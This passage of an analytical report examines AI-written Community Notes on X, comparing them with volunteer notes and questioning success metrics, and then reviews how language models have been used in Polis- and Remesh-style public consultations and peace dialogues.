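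MIT researchers Haiwen Li and Michiel Bakker built an AI writer that drafts one note per post and uses ClaimOpinion only to reject weak drafts. Mahadevan's *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check* describes a political fact-checking bot that declines most posts and submits a note only when it finds evidence that clearly matches the claim. Most other operators have not published their methods, and none of the documented writers uses a simulated jury.

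AI writers might do well because they write clearly, find good sources or avoid difficult posts, so their success alone is not evidence that search helps. Miller and colleagues could separate the effect of search from these other causes by submitting the first of the three drafts on some posts and the highest-scoring one on others, but they report no such comparison.

### AI and human notes on the same posts

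The most careful comparison with volunteers tests the writer that doesn't search. Li and Bakker first published it in April 2026 as *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, and it later appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference, as *Can LLMs Contribute to Cooperative Fact-Checking?* For each post, Grok looked for evidence, and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, decided whether to write a note and, if so, wrote it without seeing existing notes. From November 2025 to January 2026, the writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on 814 of those posts, and 42,521 contributors gave the AI and human notes 108,169 ratings.

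Human notes earned helpful status more often than AI notes (18.0% compared with 13.1%). But X showed posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them, so people had often written notes first. The median human note had 51 ratings and the median AI note had 22, and the bridging formula penalises notes with few ratings. Li and Bakker therefore compared the notes in several other ways.

| Comparison | AI notes | Human notes |
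|---|---|---|
| Helpful status, all notes | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Helpful status, notes with at least 50 ratings | 29.4% | 28.8% |
| Helpful status, notes written within 30 minutes of each other | 21.6% | 20.7% |
| Average score, using only people who rated every note on the post | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Preferred by people who rated both, ignoring ties | 54.4% | 45.6% |

AI and human notes are rated about the same, with a small advantage for AI. The comparison of notes written within half an hour of each other includes only 102 AI notes, and the comparison using shared raters has only about eight ratings per note. The second comparison also doesn't control for the order in which raters read the notes, so what they learned from one may have affected their rating of the next.

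Li and Bakker's main analysis uses all the individual ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1. It allows for differences between raters and between notes, and estimates the AI notes' advantage with a rater at viewpoint f, where negative values lean left, as

advantage = 0.104 − 0.087f − 0.190f²

The advantage of AI notes is 0.10 at the centre and at −0.5, but only 0.01 at +0.5. Beyond about +0.55, the formula gives human notes the advantage. Li and Bakker describe the AI notes' advantage as extending across the political spectrum, and right-leaning raters as a group did find AI notes helpful more often than human notes (73% against 67%). But when the researchers adjusted for who rated which note, the advantage with that group fell to about 0.01. An advantage that exists mostly at the centre and on the left is less useful in a system that requires approval from both sides.

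AI and human notes also failed for different reasons. Among ratings other than "helpful", raters said the note wasn't needed in 37% of cases for AI notes and 26% for human notes. The unneeded AI notes often corrected a joke or an opinion. Human notes drew more complaints about bias and poor sources. Choosing among drafts can help with bias and sourcing, but it can't prevent an unnecessary note if every draft corrects the same joke.

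One draft from a small model did about as well as volunteers on the same posts, so a system that uses search would have to beat that single draft as well as the volunteers.

### What the 88.8% success rate leaves out

R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, reached a more favourable conclusion in June 2026. In its seven months of data, 18.0% of the 31,464 notes by AI accounts earned helpful status, compared with 8.9% of human notes.

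Much of that gap may come from the choice of posts. AI writers work from lists of posts that users have flagged, while people can write about anything. On the posts in Li and Bakker's study, human notes succeeded 18.0% of the time, twice the human average in R Street's data and the same as the AI average.

R Street also calculates a "verdict success rate", the share of notes with a verdict that were judged helpful. The rate is 88.8% for AI notes (5,673 of 6,391) and 68.5% for human notes (35,118 of 51,248). It is meant to measure quality without penalising notes that few people rated. But it leaves out 80% of AI notes and 87% of human notes, including those with plenty of ratings that split along political lines. A writer with ten helpful notes, one unhelpful note and 89 notes that divided the two sides would score 91%, even though those 89 are the important failures for a method that aims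 at agreement across a divide.

Writers can also raise this rate by deleting notes that are doing badly. By June 2026, the Community Writer checked its notes every minute and could delete one after as few as three ratings. For this reason, Miller and colleagues count deleted notes as low quality.

R Street used the verdict success rate to predict that 6,193 of another 7,040 AI notes, which had attracted little attention, would earn helpful status if people rated them. That is probably far too many. Li and Bakker's AI notes would also have a verdict success rate above 90%, but only 19% of those with at least ten ratings, and 29% of those with at least 50, earned helpful status. At those rates, between about 1,300 and 2,100 of the 7,040 notes would earn it.

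### Drafts that contributors revise

A Collaborative Note on X starts when an established note writer flags a post. Grok drafts the note and then revises it, and contributors can rate each version and suggest changes. Grok replaces a version rated unhelpful fairly readily, but replaces one with helpful status only for a strong reason. The note locks after two weeks without a change.

In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues analysed every Collaborative Note up to 5 May 2026, a total of 19,146 note versions written for 10,600 posts. Contributors gave 211,850 pieces of feedback, about 5% of which included a written suggestion. The most common suggestions disputed a claim in the note (40%). Another 21% concerned Community Notes policy, often whether the post needed a note, and about 5% objected to AI-written notes as such. Grok adopted 38% of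 criticisms of sources but only 1% of value judgements.

Later versions scored higher than first versions, and the gains were larger after Grok adopted a suggestion that disputed a claim. De, Slaughter and colleagues conclude that feedback improves the notes. This is plausible, but the scores could also rise for other reasons. Some first versions score badly because they happen to get unsympathetic raters. Grok is more likely to rewrite those notes, and the next version would score higher on average even if its text were no better. The raters also change, since only 41% of those who rated a first version rated the second. Leaving a random sample of poorly rated notes unrevised would show how much of the improvement comes from the revision.

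Only 1.8% of Collaborative Notes earned helpful status, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human notes from the same period. If the 1.8% counts every version separately, the share of posts with a successful Collaborative Note could be as high as 3.3%. Some of these posts may have been harder to write notes for, because 76.5% had no ordinary note. But the main obstacle seems to be a shortage of raters. Five people rated the median Collaborative Note across all its versions, half the number of ratings a note needs in practice to earn helpful status.

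Search could make better use of those few people. Grok could write 20 revisions after each round of feedback, and a rating predictor could choose the one that contributors see next. De, Slaughter and colleagues similarly propose using a predictor to help decide which suggestions to adopt.

### Half of the visible notes

AI writers' share of displayed notes grew quickly. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* reported in November 2025 that eight AI accounts were writing between 5% and 10% of the notes that the public saw each day. According to Indicator, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of displayed notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. By June, the Community Writer alone accounted for 52% of notes with helpful status and 55% of their views.

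Indicator described the people behind the leading accounts as a small group of hobbyists and researchers. Independent developers did start the trend. In *World's First AI Community Note* (Young), one of them reports that his project's notes had over 700,000 views in three weeks. But in October 2026, DiResta reported in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X itself runs the six AI accounts that now dominate the system. These accounts presumably belong to the Community Writer, which operates through several accounts.

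Miller and colleagues argue that AI notes add to human ones instead of replacing them. The number of notes earning helpful status each day rose by 86% between the start of September 2025, just before the first AI writer, and September 2026. But their figures also suggest some replacement. If AI writers still supplied at least 52% of helpful notes in September 2026, as they did in June, human notes made up at most 48% of a total 1.86 times as large. The number of helpful human notes would then have fallen by roughly 11% or more.

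The posts don't clearly show whether AI notes add to human notes or replace them. In June, 42% of the posts with a helpful note had no human note. Miller and colleagues infer that contributors saw the AI note and felt no need to write another. If so, AI notes replaced some that people would otherwise have written, though this may have been a good use of everyone's time.

People still cover posts that AI writers miss. In the same month, 30% of posts with a helpful note had no AI note. People later wrote notes on 45% of the posts that Li and Bakker's AI writer skipped for lack of evidence, and 12% of these skipped posts got a helpful human note. People wrote notes on 94% of the sports posts in this group.

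### Raters' time

Language models can write far more notes than volunteers can rate. In the seven months R Street studied, contributors said 277,282 times that an AI note wasn't needed. If each rating took 90 seconds, as R Street assumes, that is about 6,900 hours of unpaid work.

The R Street Institute calculates that AI notes nevertheless use fewer ratings, at 304 per helpful note compared with 908 for human notes. In June, the Community Writer produced 52% of helpful notes with 22% of all ratings, or nearly four times as many helpful notes per rating as everyone else combined. It achieves this partly by dropping weak notes early, so the result is better evidence for screening notes than for choosing among drafts. A longer search among drafts would not add to raters' work, because they see only the chosen draft, and it could save them time if that draft were rated helpful more often.

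Raters also can't prevent all the harm from a bad note. CJR describes an AI draft that falsely claimed a video of an October 2025 protest in Boston was from 2017. The note never earned helpful status, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted. A search for approval might not have caught the mistake, because a confident correction with a date can look helpful to someone who doesn't check it.

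### Similar notes and missing ratings

If one system writes half of the visible notes and overlooks a kind of evidence, it will overlook it on thousands of posts. Li and Bakker's AI writer cited Reuters in 7.7% of its notes, while people did so in 1.6% of theirs. It cited posts on X in 4.2% of its notes, while people did so in 18.7%, often to show where a claim or video came from. Other AI writers may cite different sources. Both of the Community Writer's models are versions of Grok, so their errors are probably related.

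This also affects the method that merges volunteers' notes, which needs several human notes with different facts. A growing share of posts may have no human notes. Merging notes from several AI writers would work only if the writers had found different facts.

Rating predictors have a related problem because they learn only from notes that people rate. If the Community Writer's screening model wrongly predicts that contributors will reject notes that cite court documents, the system stops submitting such notes. Contributors then never rate them, and the next model trains on data that contain no evidence of the mistake. Deleting notes early has a similar but milder effect because it prevents later ratings that might have saved them.

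X could limit this by submitting a small random sample of the drafts that its models would normally reject, and by leaving some poorly rated notes up. That would use some of the time that screening saves. The Community Writer can already submit a note from each of its two models on a random 10% of posts. This keeps some variety in the data, but both notes have passed the same checks, so it can't reveal good notes that the checks wrongly exclude.

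R Street proposes easing the shortage of raters by adding AI raters, trained on human ratings from different political perspectives and given less weight than people. Li and colleagues want to leave the ratings to people, which is safer if the AI writers also use a predictor to search for notes that will be rated well. With AI raters, the search could find notes that the AI raters score highly because they share the predictor's errors, and those ratings would help get the notes shown to the public. If later predictors were also trained on those ratings, the errors would start to look like human preferences in the data.

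## Use in public consultations and peace dialogues

Organisers of public consultations were looking for common ground among thousands of people before language models could write usable statements. On two platforms, Polis and Remesh, participants write the candidate statements and vote on them. Polis, which dates from 2012, lets people submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. On Remesh, a moderator asks everyone open questions, and participants vote on each other's answers and choose between pairs of answers.

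### Common ground without generated text

*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) explains how the platform finds opposing groups. The platform records votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, drops anyone with fewer than seven votes, and fills each gap with the statement's average vote. It then reduces the table to a two-dimensional map, on which people who vote alike are close together, and divides the map into two to five opinion groups.

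If V members of a group voted on a statement and A of them agreed, Polis estimates the group's approval as

P = (1 + A) / (2 + V)

The added 1 and 2 stop a statement with a single "agree" vote from scoring 100%. The statement's consensus score is the product of P across all the groups.

Suppose 98 people in one group and 18 in another vote on two statements. The first statement gets 90 "agree" votes from the larger group and 9 from the smaller, so its score is 0.91 × 0.50 = 0.46. The second statement gets 69 and 13, so its score is 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49. The second statement ranks higher, although 71% of all voters agree with it and 85% agree with the first.

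On Remesh, organisers usually define the groups in advance, for example by age or party, and rank statements by the lowest agreement rate in any group. This rule also ranks the second statement higher, by 70% to 50%. Unlike the Polis score, the lowest rate doesn't automatically fall as the number of groups grows. For example, the Polis score is 0.33 for five groups with 80% approval each, but 0.36 for two groups with 60% each.

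Polis was first used on a large scale in national policy in 2015, when Taiwan consulted the public on regulating Uber. Nearly 2,000 people took part, and moderation and the seven-vote rule left 1,238 of them and 98 statements. Participants split into supporters and opponents of Uber, but both groups wanted fair regulation and liability insurance. The next steps in vTaiwan, the process that hosted the consultation, were face-to-face talks and then legislation.

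The wording of the statements mattered. Uber's opponents tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers had bad manners, but they didn't dispute that the taxi service could improve. Polis could find this agreement only because somebody had submitted a statement expressing it.

### Where a language model enters

A language model could supply the missing wording. In *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (Small, Vendrov and colleagues, 2023), Polis's developers and researchers at the AI company Anthropic considered this and other uses, such as sorting statements by topic, summarising the results and predicting missing votes. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) similarly distinguishes summarising opinions from representing people by predicting their judgements.

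Small, Vendrov and colleagues gave Anthropic's model Claude a summary of a 2018 Polis consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, and asked for new consensus statements. One of the six it wrote included the sentence "Compromise and understanding can go a long way." The statements were not put to a vote. Many residents would probably have agreed with that one, but it wouldn't have helped the city decide what to build.

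The table compares five consultations with the Habermas Machine's virtual assembly, which was an experiment.

| Project | What the AI did | What organisers or participants selected for broad approval |
|---|---|---|
| Uber in Taiwan, 2015 | No language model | Participants' statements |
| US guidelines for AI assistants, 2023 | Wrote policy clauses | Participants' responses |
| Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, 2024 | Merged and reworded statements | Participants' statements |
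| Taiwan's assembly on AI and information, 2024 | Facilitated discussions | Ideas that a table accepted |
| Bowling Green, 2025 | Sorted and summarised ideas | Participants' ideas |
| Habermas Machine assembly, 2023 | Wrote drafts and predicted rankings | The model's drafts |

Only the last project searched a pool of machine-written drafts for the one with the highest predicted approval. The other projects can show how people respond to AI-assisted consultation, but not what that search adds.

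### Guidelines for AI assistants

*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) used Remesh to write guidelines on how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. For each topic, 250 to 300 Americans answered open questions and voted on some of each other's responses. Software estimated how they would have voted on the rest. GPT-4 then turned the responses with the broadest agreement into policy clauses and estimated how well the responses supported each clause.

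The organisers chose among these clauses by hand. Experts they found through personal contacts helped refine the draft, and a second group of 250 to 300 people commented on it. Finally, about 1,000 people voted. Each run took about two weeks and cost $9,544 to $12,000 in recruitment.

Overall support was 75% for the medical guidelines, 78% for those on vaccines and 81% for those on conflicts. The lowest support in any demographic group was 70%, 72% and 75% respectively. Support for individual clauses varied more. In the medical guidelines, 81% supported having the assistant make clear that it isn't a doctor, while 63% supported having it share research without giving a diagnosis or treatment advice.

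These results show that most people found the guidelines acceptable, but the study didn't compare them with another draft. GPT-4 might have written equally acceptable guidelines from a single prompt, without public input. Voters also learned how the guidelines had been developed before voting, which may have raised support. Konya and colleagues call the work a proof of concept, so an AI company would still have had to adopt the guidelines.

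### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

Between April and July 2024, several of the same researchers worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society groups. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* describes separate dialogues with Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel. About 100 people took part in the separate dialogues, and about 120 in the joint dialogue that followed.

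Participants in the separate dialogues were asked what their side would refuse to do and what it would not accept from the other. Israeli Jews said that justifying the 7 October attack was a red line. When facilitators from both sides reviewed this, some worried that it would prevent any discussion of why the attack had happened. The facilitators talked it through, without a search over wordings, and agreed that participants could explain the attack's causes but not claim that it was morally right.

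For the joint dialogue, the team selected the participants' statements with the highest predicted agreement in whichever group agreed least. It also used the Community Notes formula, so that one wrong prediction about a small subgroup wouldn't exclude a useful statement. GPT-4 extracted the distinct ideas and reworded them, keeping participants' own phrases where possible. Language experts checked the results, and representatives of all sides reviewed them. Every participant could then vote on every final statement, so the published agreement rates contain no predicted votes.

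The final vote covered five demands to world leaders and five messages to people in the region. Each demand had at least 90% agreement in every group, and participants ranked an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages first. The team combined the demands into a joint letter for the Alliance to use in briefings and advocacy. The reported votes cover the demands but not the letter's opening and closing appeals.

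The five messages to residents show that the statements with the most agreement can differ from those participants consider most important. A call to end the occupation and settlement expansion had the lowest minimum agreement, at 84%, but participants ranked it second in importance. Recognition of both peoples' right to self-determination had the highest minimum agreement, at 96%, but ranked fourth. A search that kept only the statement with the broadest agreement would have discarded the call that participants ranked second.

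The researchers acknowledge that vague statements win approval more easily than concrete ones. The participants had also chosen to work for peace, so their agreement rates are weak evidence of what Israelis and Palestinians in general would approve. Even so, with a language model, a synthesis that can take months of negotiation took a few hours, and the model helped people take part in Hebrew, Arabic and English.

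### Bowling Green and Taiwan

Bowling Green held a much larger Polis consultation in February and March 2025 on what the area should become by 2050. According to the official report, *We Asked. You answered*, 7,890 residents cast 1,034,868 votes. Jigsaw's *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age* reports 3,940 ideas. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, used its Gemini-based tool Sensemaker to sort the ideas into topics and write summaries. Residents wrote the ideas, and their votes measured agreement.

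The consultation stored no demographic data, so nobody can check whether the voters resembled the county's population. A national follow-up tried to avoid this problem by recruiting a sample of about 2,500 people from every congressional district, balanced by age, race, party and other characteristics, according to PBS's *What Could BG Be Goes Nationwide*.

In Bowling Green, volunteers in eight groups combined the public's ideas with their own. Consultants and a steering committee then merged the groups' recommendations into nine priorities, which went to the county's governing body in April 2026 as Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026). One priority includes developing the riverfront. The county's leader said in Bowling Green Daily News' *What Could BG Be?* that over 80% of the feedback on this idea was positive. The consultation may have helped get the idea into the plan, but the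 volunteers' own discussions may have too.

Taiwan used AI differently in March 2024, when it held an assembly on false information and deepfakes. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, says the government texted 200,000 random phone numbers and chose 447 people to match the wider population. They met online at tables of ten. AI only facilitated the discussions, and participants had to convince the other nine people at their table before an idea could go further.

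*2024/3台湾の熟義でプラットフォームに責任を求める声は減少している*, a page of Japanese notes, quotes results from Taiwan's digital ministry. After the discussions, 85.3% of participants agreed that large platforms should bear the main responsibility for the integrity of information, down 3.2 percentage points from before. Support for substantial fines fell 4.4 points to 85.5%. Most participants therefore already held these views before the discussions.

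There is no documented case of a government using the Habermas Machine or its published code in a real decision. The closest public use is Habermolt, a website where AI agents give opinions for their users, but its statements are not used to make decisions. In a 2025 talk described in The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025), Tessler called the approach "minimally deliberative" because it loses the emotional cues and personal bonds of a meeting. It was still unclear how the approach would work in larger groups and formal policymaking.

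### From five people to thousands

Getting a language model to read everyone's opinions is no longer the main technical obstacle. Opinions given to the Habermas Machine averaged 65 words, and 1,000 opinions of that length come to 65,000 words, or roughly 87,000 tokens. Small, Vendrov and colleagues first used a version of Claude that could read about 8,000 tokens at once, so they had to process statements in batches. By the end of their study, they had a version that could read 100,000 tokens.

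A model may neglect minority views even when it can read every opinion, as the models in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* did. People can't easily check for this, because reading 65,000 words at 240 words a minute takes about four and a half hours.

Missing votes are a harder problem. In Bowling Green, people cast about a million votes, or 3.3% of the roughly 31 million there would have been if every participant had voted on all 3,940 ideas. Polis fills the gaps with averages, which makes people with few votes look more typical than they are. To compensate, it multiplies each person's distance from the centre of the map by √(C/c), where C is the number of statements and c is the number that person voted on. For someone with seven votes in the Uber consultation, this would have multiplied both the distance and any error in the original estimate by 3.7.

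A language model can use the content of the statements as well as the votes. Small, Vendrov and colleagues gave a model a participant's earlier votes and asked whether that person would agree with another statement. Its probabilities were almost perfectly calibrated, and it was at least 90% confident in most cases. This is encouraging for predicting the views of people who vote but write nothing, since the Habermas Machine's predictor relies on a written opinion.

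The test covered participants as a whole, though, and the researchers warn that predictions could be systematically wrong for people with unusual combinations of views. A search is most likely to miss these people's objections. The researchers suggest publishing actual and predicted votes side by side, with margins of error, and reject replacing participants with simulations.

### A thousand people at tables of ten

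Some of the Habermas Machine's researchers proposed a layered process meant to make large consultations easier to check. It would turn 1,000 opinions into 100 table statements, then ten cluster statements, and finally one statement.

With 16 drafts per statement, the 111 searches would need 1,776 drafts and 17,760 predicted ratings. A single search over all 1,000 opinions would need 16 drafts and 16,000 ratings, so layering requires slightly more ratings and far more drafts. The advantage of layering is that each prompt contains only ten texts. If group statements average 126 words, a resident could check every step from their own opinion to the final statement by reading about 3,200 words, which takes 13 minutes.

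A point can disappear at any layer. Suppose a statement includes a point only if at least three of the ten texts it is based on do. If 100 of the 1,000 people want an exemption for manual workers and each sits at a different table, no table's statement will mention it. With random seating, about seven tables would have three or more supporters, but the chance of the exemption reaching the final statement would still be less than one in 2,000.

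If 200 people wanted the exemption, it would almost certainly survive. Under this rule, a view with less than about 13% support tends to become less common at each layer, while a more popular one tends to become more common. The final statement would therefore exaggerate the difference between a view with 10% support and one with 20%.

Deliberate seating could affect the final statement more than the number of people who support a proposal. Just 27 people could get the exemption into the statement by sitting three to a table, at three tables in each of three clusters. Organisers should therefore assign seats at random and publish the method, although random seating doesn't protect small minorities.

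A veto at each table wouldn't solve the problem. Under the proportional veto rule that Chooi and colleagues recommend, one person at a table of ten can block a draft only if they prefer more than 90% of the pool to it, so in a pool of 16 they can block only the draft they like least. At the next layer, table statements take the place of voters, and none of them contains the minority's view. As a result, 100 people who together could have blocked a draft in a single large vote can no longer do so.

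One remedy is to pass a list of omitted points upwards with each statement. If 100 tables each list one member's objection about the same exemption, the next search can count 100 objections. Before adopting a final statement, organisers could also have all 1,000 people vote on it and on a rival statement produced by a single search over everyone's opinions. Comparing the votes by people's original opinions, not by table, would show whether layering had reduced a minority's influence.

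### Who approves the final text

The safeguards a consultation needs depend on how officials will use its output. In Bowling Green, the summaries were used as input to further work, and volunteers could return to the original ideas if a summary seemed wrong. The report advises readers to verify its conclusions before using them for decisions, but this protection works only if someone with time and influence does so.

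A draft statement needs approval from the people it claims to represent, as in the peacebuilders' dialogue. But a yes-or-no vote on a single draft gives a lot of power to whoever chose it. If a specific pension proposal and an empty one would each get 80% approval, the organisers decide which becomes the group's position. Participants would have more say if they could choose among several drafts or decide to issue no statement.

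None of these projects used a language model to produce a legally binding text. That would require much more, including a fair way to choose participants and a way to challenge the result. Weinberg (2026) wrote for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, that democratic institutions lack the capacity to govern AI-assisted deliberation in ways that serve democracy. A council could start with a narrower use, such as drafting options for a vote it already plans to hold.

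Participants should also be able to correct predictions about themselves. Before the final selection, the program could show each person how it predicts they would vote on five leading drafts and ask for their real votes. With 1,000 people, this would yield up to 5,000 real votes, enough to measure the predictor's error separately for fairly small groups. Many people won't respond, just as few Habermolt users revised their opinions. Organisers should report how many votes each group confirmed, and not treat silence as agreement with the prediction.
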